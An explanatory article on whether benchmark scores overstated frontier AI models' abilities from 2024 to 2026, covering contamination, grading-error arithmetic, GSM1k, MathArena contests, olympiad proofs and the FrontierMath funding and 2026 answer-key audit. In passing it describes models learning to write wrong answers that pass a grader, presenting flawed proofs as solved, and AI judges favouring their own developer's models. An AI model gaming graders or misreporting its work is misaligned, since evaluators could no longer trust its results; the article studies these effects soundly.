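# Whether benchmark scores overstated what frontier AI models could do, 2024–2026

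## What a benchmark score claims and how it can be wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare models. A model's score is normally the share of tasks it passes. Between 2024 and 2026, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date) reached very high scores on tests of mathematics, science, programming and office work. Employers automated much less work in those years than many people had expected from the scores.

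Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that one of the most confusing things about current models is that they do well on tests that look hard while their economic impact seems "dramatically behind". He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research group Epoch AI, described a similar surprise on its podcast in 2026 about GPQA, a well-known benchmark of graduate-level science questions that a reader cannot answer just by searching the web. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would handle such questions, he would have predicted far bigger effects on the economy than he had seen by the time models got about half of them right.

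### How researchers build, run and grade a benchmark

The basic design of a benchmark is decades old. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), describes it as a simple trick: split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do whatever they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) explains that each test item pairs an input with a reference answer, which is the desired output, and that a metric turns the model's outputs into a number. Competition over these numbers has steered the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the start of the deep learning revolution to 2012, when a neural network far outscored its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying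 images.

Writing good test questions takes work. For GPQA, experts reviewed one another's questions and tried questions from outside their own field, to confirm that a physicist, for example, would find the chemistry questions hard. Until recently, most benchmarks fit the description in Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*: text-only, easy to grade, short, and still easier for human experts than for AI. These properties are convenient in a test, but much paid work has few of them.

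To run a benchmark, a tester gives a model tasks in a test setup, which includes the instructions, tools, memory and number of attempts. For an exam question, the setup may be little more than a prompt. For a task that takes many steps on a computer, it also includes a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results.

A program, a second AI model or a person can grade a benchmark answer. Programs either compare the answer with a reference answer or run software tests on it, as in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects. People grade the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a reference answer, 17.1% on AI judges and 13.0% on human ratings.

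### Three meanings of "overstated"

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 100 tax questions. Someone who says this score overstates the model's ability could mean that the grader passed 15 wrong answers and only 65 are correct. Or all 80 answers may be correct, but the model would get only 60 right on 100 new tax questions of the same kind and difficulty. That 20-point loss is a fresh-task drop. The complaint could also be that people misinterpret the score. The model may get 80 right on new questions too, but a manager may then conclude that it can do 80% of a tax adviser's job. The job includes getting records out of clients and noticing what they left out, which the benchmark didn't test.

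Measurement error is the part of the gap between score and real performance that comes from faulty grading, contamination or selective reporting. Wrong grades and score drops on fresh tasks are examples. The manager made a different kind of mistake, because the score was accurate for what it covered. If the model cannot chase missing records when the firm tries it on client work, the firm has found a capability gap, which is a part of real work that the model cannot do and the benchmark did not test.

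A deployment gap is work that a model could do to standard but that nobody yet uses it for. A firm might be waiting for its insurer, lack software that connects the model to client files, or not have tried. Automation can then fall far short of the model's ability even if the score is accurate.

### What pushes scores up and down

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Splitting data into training and test sets is meant to prevent it, but frontier models learn from enormous collections of web text, and researchers publish most benchmarks on the web. Hardt notes in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that testers neither know nor control what a model was trained on. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even where developers act in good faith, and they warn that closely related material and memorised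 fragments of an answer can also help a model. The usual defence is a hidden test set, whose questions the benchmark's makers keep from the public and, as far as possible, from model developers.

Benchmark-targeted training is training or tuning that a developer chooses in order to raise a particular benchmark's score, and it can happen even if the test has not leaked. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, all the AI companies have teams producing practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading signal adjusts it. He thinks these teams take inspiration, perhaps without meaning to, from the tests on which the company wants to look good at release. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a student who practises for 100 hours and also does well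 will probably have the better career.

This is an insider's conjecture, which Sutskever offered as one of two possible explanations. It fits more than one meaning of "overstated". If the practice helps only with the quirks of one benchmark, the score will fall on fresh tasks, and the overstatement is measurement error. If the first student can solve new contest problems just as well, the contest score is accurate, and the mistake is treating it as a measure of general programming skill.

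The other two possible causes, faulty tests and lenient grading, both produce false acceptances, in which a grader marks a wrong or incomplete answer as correct. A faulty test might have an error in the answer key, or a software check that covers only part of the task. Lenient grading applies a low standard, for example when a judge looks only for the general gist of a good answer. AI judges are also biased in their own favour, according to Hardt's essay.

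Errors that make scores too low get less attention. In a false rejection, a grader fails a correct answer, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or because the model wrote the right number in an unexpected format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured output format, which can add its own difficulty. Poor test setups also lower scores. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the scaffold greatly affects results on tests of multi-step computer work, especially for weaker models, and the largest source of evaluation errors is bugs and instability in the online services testers use to access models. Those bugs affect newer models most, so the first outside test of a new model can easily produce a score that is too low.

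Misreporting by developers seems to be a small part of the problem, at least on GPQA. Epoch AI ran the benchmark on leading models from 2023 to 2025 and compared the results with the developers' figures. Most agreed closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation was rare. But a rerun with the same questions and answer key reproduces any contamination and any errors in the key, so close agreement is mainly evidence of honest reporting.

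### How grading errors change a score

The effect of false acceptances and false rejections follows from simple arithmetic. Let *c* be the share of tasks that a model truly solved, *a* the false rejection rate (the share of correct answers that the grader fails) and *b* the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that the grader passes). The expected score *s* is

*s* = *c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*b*

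The first term counts correct answers that pass, and the second counts wrong answers that pass. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. Statisticians use it to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

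Suppose a model solves 70% of a benchmark, and a strict grader fails 15% of correct answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. The model's score is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.625, or 62.5%. A second model solves only 50% of a similar benchmark, but its grader fails just 5% of correct answers and passes 40% of wrong ones. That model's score is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.675, or 67.5%. The second model scores five percentage points higher, although its true solve rate is 20 points lower.

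Whether a score is too high or too low depends on the model as well as the grader. The two kinds of error cancel when *c* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is 40% for the strict grader and about 89% for the lenient one. The score is too high when *c* is below that point and too low when it is above, so as models improve, the same grader can overstate their performance at first and understate it later. A perfect model would score 85% with the strict grader, and a model that solved nothing would score 40% with the lenient one. Grading errors also shrink the differences between models' scores, so a true difference of ten points becomes 7.5 with the strict grader and 5.5 with the lenient one.

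Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can work backwards to the true share, as long as the two rates add up to less than 1:

*c* = (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

Someone has to estimate both rates by checking a sample of graded answers by hand, and small samples leave wide margins of error. In an example from Lee and colleagues, where the raw score is 30%, *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.30, it takes about 200 hand-checked answers to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, however large the benchmark is.

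The correction treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but they can differ between models. A model trained against a particular kind of grader may have learned to write wrong answers that pass, which would raise *b* for that model alone. The correction also doesn't account for contamination, because a memorised correct answer counts towards *c*, so detecting contamination requires tasks the model hasn't seen.

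### Validity and the main explanations

A score with no grading errors and no contamination can still be poor evidence for what people conclude from it. It may lack construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability such as mathematical reasoning is a construct, which nobody can measure directly the way one can measure height. Researchers have to look for indirect signs that a test measures it, such as whether several tests of the same ability agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities.

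GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right number. Bean and colleagues, who use it as an example, judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". The choice of questions can also make a score misleading. Contests that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on contest problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

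For the review, 29 expert reviewers examined papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures suggest that benchmark makers rarely did the work needed to support claims about whole jobs. They do not show that scores were too high, because the reviewers examined papers and did not retest models. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review.

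Hardt's essay gives a different reason for caution about absolute numbers. Image models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other datasets, even one designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Their accuracy figures, however, did not carry over, even between similar datasets, so a score such as 80% was always a less dependable measure of ability than a model's rank. Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. He adds that their stability does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks used to compare today's language models.

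Three explanations of the automation shortfall follow from all this, and more than one can be true of the same benchmark.

One way a benchmark score can be wrong is by being inflated. Eriksson and colleagues surveyed about 100 critical studies and found that recurring complaints included contamination and the gaming of results. Sutskever's explanation also partly involves inflation, but he puts at least as much weight on models' weak ability to carry a skill from one setting to another.

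Another view is that scores were sound but narrow. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argued on its podcast that, barring outright cheating, a model that does well on a benchmark will do well on similar tasks, and that people expected too much from benchmarks. He discussed GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, whose tasks come with all the documents a model needs and end in a single written product. A high score is evidence that people can delegate self-contained tasks of that sort, but he thought it foolish to expect it to mean that whole occupations would soon be automated. Adamczewski accepted much of this but doubted that naive readers fully explained the problem. Designers keep trying to measure something broad, and models keep scoring well but turning out less useful than expected. This suggested to him that long, complicated work may be inherently hard to capture in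 a test.

The remaining explanation is that the scores were sound and adoption lagged. Burnham also gave this some support, saying that even if progress had stopped at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, it would have taken a while to work out how to use that technology everywhere.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If scores were inflated, they should fall when someone regrades the answers or substitutes fresh questions. If scores were sound but narrow, they should stay about the same under both checks, and the same models should fail at whole jobs. If the cause is slow adoption, models should do whole jobs to an acceptable standard in trials while most employers still don't use them.

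## School and contest mathematics: old questions against new ones

One way to check a score for contamination is to give the model new questions and measure how much its score drops. Mathematics suits this method because answers are easy to check and contest organisers write new problems every year.

### A replica of a school test

By mid-2024, developers were reporting scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would score as well on new questions. They worked at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, and built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new questions closely modeled on GSM8K.

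Annotators looked at three GSM8K questions that take the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new question with that number of steps, without help from AI. Other annotators solved each new question without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any question on which the answers differed. This check and a later audit cut the set from 2,108 questions to 1,375. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because language models do worse with bigger numbers even when a problem is otherwise the same.

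People could barely tell the new GSM1k questions from the old GSM8K ones. Annotators shown one new question among four old ones picked it out 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions and 4.36 GSM1k questions, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. The team also tested two language models whose training data predates GSM8K, but this check is weak because the largest version of GPT-2 solved under 1% of either set.

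These are some of the results, as percentages of questions solved (the changes come from unrounded scores):

| Model | GSM8K (old) | GSM1k (new) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
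| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

Some of these scores are lower than the ones developers published, partly because the grader marked correct answers wrong when they were in an unexpected format. The grader treated the old and new questions the same way, so the differences between the two scores are still informative. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models scored lower on the new questions in almost every version and size, as did the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser extent. The frontier models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about as well on the new questions as on the old. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

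Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of memorisation. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, and text from its training data usually gets a higher one. Models that gave the GSM8K questions higher probabilities also tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly. (The abstract calls the same figure a squared correlation, which would be a stronger link.)

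The connection is modest, and some models did not fit it. Math-Shepherd gave the old questions a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that scored individual reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this leaked correct chains of reasoning without the questions. The Llemma models' public training data included a few GSM8K questions, but their scores hardly dropped. Some of the remaining drops may have occurred because developers collected training data that resembled GSM8K, or picked whichever version of a model scored best on it.

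The strongest models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because they could solve the questions anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the old questions and can solve a share *c* of questions without memorisation. If the memorised questions are as hard as the rest, its expected score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*c* on the old set and *c* on the new one, a drop of *m*(1 − *c*). Phi-2's drop would then mean that it had memorised about 13% of GSM8K. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the new questions, so memorising even a quarter of the old ones would have raised its score by less than two points, too little to detect reliably with sets of this size.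 GSM1k is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o's score was about right, but weak evidence that the model had not memorised any questions.

### New contests every year

Scores can be inflated more on harder questions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong US high-school students, with 30 questions a year across two papers and whole-number answers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that runs models on new contests within hours or days of their release, before the questions could plausibly enter a training run. Each model attempts each question four times. A program and an AI judge both check the final answers, and a person reviews any disagreements, so grading errors should be rare.

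The team compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year, with their scores on AIME 2025. Since some years are harder than others, it used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if a student needed 65% to reach the top tenth in 2024 and 60% in 2025, a model that scored 60% on the 2025 contest should have scored about 65% on the 2024 one.

Many models exceeded their expected scores on AIME 2024, often by 10% to 20%. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so by about 40%. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. Balunovic and colleagues suggest this less prominent contest was less likely to be in training data.

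These estimates are much rougher than the ones from GSM1k. If the excess is in percentage points, 10 to 20 points amounts to three to six questions out of 30. The team's margins of error are probably too narrow, because they treat the four attempts at a question as independent when such attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Using human results to gauge difficulty also assumes that questions harder for students are harder for models. The 2024 questions might simply have suited language models better. The HMMT result makes that less likely but can't rule it out, because it comes from a different set of questions.

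Scores on the new contest were still very high. OpenAI released o3-mini days before AIME 2025, and at its highest reasoning setting the model scored 86.7%, slightly above the 84.4% that MathArena gives for the top 1% of human contestants. Model rankings also changed little from one contest to another, which fits Hardt's argument that rankings are more reliable than absolute scores. AIME 2024 scores may have been 10 or 20 points too high for many models, but memorisation cannot explain most of the best models' performance.

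By May 2026 these contests had become too easy to show differences between the leading models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an update on MathArena, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. OpenAI released that model in April, about two months after the contests, so prior exposure to the problems is harder to rule out than it was for o3-mini. MathArena had also collected twelve problems from 2025 contests that every model it tested in August 2025 had failed. The best score on those problems had since reached 80%.

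### From final answers to full proofs

A final-answer contest gives full credit for a correct number, however the model reached it, but mathematicians usually need a proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested how well models write proofs, using the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify through contests such as AIME. The USAMO has six problems, each worth seven points. The team ran the first models within hours of the problems' release.

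The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. They wrote a marking scheme for each problem, because the organisers don't publish one, and practised on three problems from 2024. Each model made four attempts at each problem, and two graders marked every solution independently.

o3-mini averaged 0.9 points out of 42, or about 2%. Six other models also scored below 5%, and only one of the 168 solutions from these seven models earned full marks. Four models that the team added later did better, mostly on the two easiest problems. The best of them, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%.

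The most common errors were gaps in logic. Models called crucial steps trivial, or checked a pattern in small cases and claimed it always held. They almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. Some errors seemed to come from training on questions with a single final answer. Developers typically have models put that answer in a box so that a program can find it. On one problem, QwQ, a later model from the same Alibaba series, correctly worked out that all even numbers met the condition, but boxed only 2.

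Contamination is a poor explanation for the gap between o3-mini's 87% on AIME and its 2% on USAMO, because the model had done very well on AIME questions that were new when it came out. The USAMO problems are harder, and they require proofs rather than final answers. On AIME, a model can often get the right number by extending a pattern from small cases. The grader is right to accept that number, but it isn't much evidence that the model could justify it. The AIME score was a roughly accurate measure of how well o3-mini could find final answers, but a bad guide to how well it could write proofs.

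Later results support this reading. In July 2025, four months after the USAMO, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached a gold-medal score at the IMO. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, both solved five of the six problems within the time limit and earned 35 of 42 points, a level that only about 10% of human entrants reached. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's system had needed two to three days of computation to solve four problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

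Both systems were experimental, and publicly available models scored much lower. Balunovic and colleagues gave six public models the same IMO problems and had each model choose the best of its 32 attempts at each problem. GPT-5 came first with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. One grader looked at some of the raw attempts and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

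Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold-level results drew on an ability already latent in the models of March 2025. Its author had written at the time that o3-mini seemed to have much of what it needed to solve the USAMO problems and that small improvements might be enough. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* offers related evidence from the 15 harder HMMT problems, where GPT-5 averaged 78% but solved all except one at least once, so its main shortcoming was reliability.

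That account may understate how much work the developers did. Google DeepMind said its own olympiad benchmarks, including one for proof writing, played a crucial part in its result, which makes that result a case of targeted training. OpenAI said its model used only general-purpose techniques. The IMO problems were new to both models, so their skill carried over to problems they had not practised.

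By 2026, the successors of models that had scored close to zero a year earlier were writing nearly perfect olympiad proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. Organisers of the Putnam, a contest for US undergraduates, gave a DeepSeek model's solutions 86%, enough to place among the top three human participants. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, became the first AI to earn a perfect IMO score in July 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and Xiaohongshu said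 it sent its model's solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

Final-answer scores still did not reliably predict how well models wrote proofs. In MathArena's 2026 results, GPT-5.4 averaged 82.3% on final-answer contests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78.3%. On the proof-based USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. The USAMO's six problems are too few for a precise comparison, but chance is unlikely to explain a 48-point gap.

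Contests also don't test whether a model can detect a false statement. For the BrokenArXiv benchmark, the MathArena team altered 87 statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if its answer disputed the statement or acknowledged having no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. A mathematician who relied on one of the weaker models would have to check every proof by hand, however well the model scored in contests.

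### Who grades the proofs

The 2025 result depended on human graders. When Petrov and colleagues had AI models grade the proofs instead, using the marking schemes and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, about 22 times what the human graders gave them. o4-mini was closer to the human graders overall but favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, its developer.

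AI graders had improved by 2026. For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used a jury of three models and had people review every solution. The jury's scores were within one percentage point of the final scores for the three evaluated models in the published comparison, but a single judge could still be far off. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.1%, 19 points above the human graders' score. It agreed with the human graders on GPT-5.4, which had few flawed proofs to accept by mistake.

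### Near-copies and other limits

Some new contest questions resemble problems already online. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to search the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems, and found similar ones for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. One AIME problem resembled a question on Quora about the bases in which *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Most of the matches were easier problems, and the team thinks the matches did not affect the overall results.

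Training data can also contain near-copies of an old benchmark's questions after a developer has removed the originals. A common filter deletes text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark question, so a reworded question can get through. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search for such rewordings in the training data of Olmo, a language model whose developers publish that data. The researchers took questions from two sources of programming problems, MBPP and CodeForces, and examined the 100 most similar pieces of text for each question. Every training dataset contained reworded versions of questions from both sources, and standard filters had missed them. A wider search would probably find more.

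*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also counts online discussions and synthetic data as material that can point a model towards an answer. This fits the Math-Shepherd case, where the reasoning may have leaked without the questions. But finding such material in a model's training data doesn't show that it raised the model's score. The Llemma models had seen exact GSM8K questions and gained little from them. The Olmo search also covered programming, so near-copies may be more or less common in mathematics than its results suggest.

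Testing models on fresh questions can completely miss contamination from reworded test questions. GSM1k closely imitates GSM8K, so a model that had practised on thousands of reworded GSM8K questions might do equally well on both sets and still be weak at other mathematics. Some researchers make new questions by changing the numbers in old ones. This takes less work but is even more likely to miss the contamination, because the method of solution stays the same.

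New questions also don't stay new, because researchers have to send them to a developer's servers to test its commercial model. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on the GSM1k questions, but kept some in reserve in case the benchmark leaked. MathArena can add questions from each new contest, but few contests a year are hard enough. Private benchmarks such as FrontierMath keep their questions out of public view for longer, but Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify the results and that some organisations may get access that others do not.

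## FrontierMath: wrong answer keys and developer access

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's private benchmark of advanced mathematics. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems, so critics suspected that its models' scores were too high. In 2026 Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems. These errors had made strong models' scores much too low.

### How FrontierMath works

Expert mathematicians write and vet FrontierMath's problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and that Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in the first three tiers and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI has published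 twelve problems as samples and normally reports scores on the rest.

A program grades the answers. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Nobody has to read the reasoning, so Epoch AI can test many models cheaply.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4, explains that the main constraint on problem writers was that the answer, however abstract the question, had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. A model is very unlikely to guess such a number, so false acceptances should be rare. But one contributor, commenting on the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, wrote that the problems vary greatly in how easy their answers are to guess.

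A model can also get the right number without using the intended mathematics. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the mathematician Jay Pantone judged models' solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. These problems turned out to be easier than their authors believed, though the grader was right to accept the answers and finding an obscure preprint is a useful research skill.

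### OpenAI's access to the problems

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%. A revised version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, was the first to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the funding in January 2025. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many did not know OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI had made them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems, which encouraged them to think no AI company would see their work.

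Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

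Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in a reply to the LessWrong post that the lack of openness had been a mistake. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had finished building the held-out set and run its own test of the model. OpenAI staff said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all.

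Several commenters thought a promise not to train on the problems did not address the larger risk. A company that can run a benchmark as often as it likes can try many versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score, without ever training on the problems. Other companies could not do this with FrontierMath because Epoch AI could not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

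### Why o3 had two different scores

Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that o4-mini, a smaller and newer OpenAI model, scored between 15% and 19%. People suggested three reasons for o3's drop from 25%: a different set of problems, less computing power and a different model.

According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch's own test used 290. This difference can account for only part of the drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set kept all the older problems, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the 110 new ones would still score about 15.5%.

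Computing power could account for much more of the difference. The results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. If that score came from a more ordinary computing budget, the budget alone could explain the whole difference. OpenAI's o3-mini showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. Glazer said in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had let the model reason for drastically longer than ordinary users could. He added that the model often used the extra time to catch and correct its own mistakes.

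The o3 model that OpenAI released also differed from the one it had shown in December. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, who works at OpenAI, said the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and everyday usefulness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier model on its own benchmark, said every released version was smaller. These changes probably lowered the FrontierMath score, but outsiders could not measure by how much because they had no access to the earlier model.

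None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have cheated. The 25% may have been accurate for an unreleased model with a very large computing budget, but it was about 15 points too high for the product that customers received a few months later.

### Scores on problems OpenAI could not see

The held-out problems offer a more direct test of whether access helped. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI could see all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 it could see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, along with their solutions, and nothing of the other 20. Epoch AI published these results on the original version of the benchmark:

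| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should have done better on the problems whose solutions the company had than on the held-out problems. In Tier 4 they did much worse. Both models attempted the same Tier 4 problems, so their results are not independent evidence, and the held-out problems may have been easier.

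In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on those whose solutions were withheld. Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant. But only 53 problems in these tiers had withheld solutions, so the margin of error is about 15 points either way, and the data are compatible with either no advantage or one of 20 points. OpenAI could also read the statements of those 53 problems, so the comparison cannot detect any benefit from practising on similar questions.

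Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on both parts of the corrected benchmark in June 2026, although Anthropic had no access to the problems. A developer could therefore reach very high scores without whatever advantage access gave OpenAI.

### The 2026 audit

There were early signs that the problems contained mistakes. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, reported in early 2025 that the first public sample problem made no sense as written because a definition contained the wrong formula. He spotted the error in five minutes, after the problem had been online for four months. Later, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems that had caused correct answers from several OpenAI models to be marked wrong.

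In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After people reviewed the problems, Epoch AI released the second version of the benchmark (v2) on June 12. It had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1 to 3 and 7 from Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as small but critical. Models' rankings on v2 were similar to before, but all models scored higher.

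The scoring formula from earlier, *s* = *c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*b*, explains why strong models had lost the most. Wrong answers almost never match a 20-digit number by chance, so *b* is close to zero and the formula reduces to

*s* ≈ *c*(1 − *a*)

If the errors fell evenly across the problems and each one caused the grader to reject a correct answer (*a* = 0.42), a model that could solve 10% of the problems would score 5.8%, losing about four points. A model that could solve 90% would score 52%, losing 38 points, and a perfect model would score only 58%. The errors therefore made almost no difference in late 2024, when the best models scored 2%, but by early 2026 they were lowering the best models' scores substantially.

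In the original Tier 4, between 17 and 19 of the 48 unpublished problems had errors, so a perfect model would probably have scored between 60% and 65%. Some earlier records were therefore closer to the achievable maximum than they appeared. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that solved 23 of the 48 problems in a test that Epoch AI ran without showing the developers the questions. Its score of 48% was at least 74% of a perfect model's likely score.

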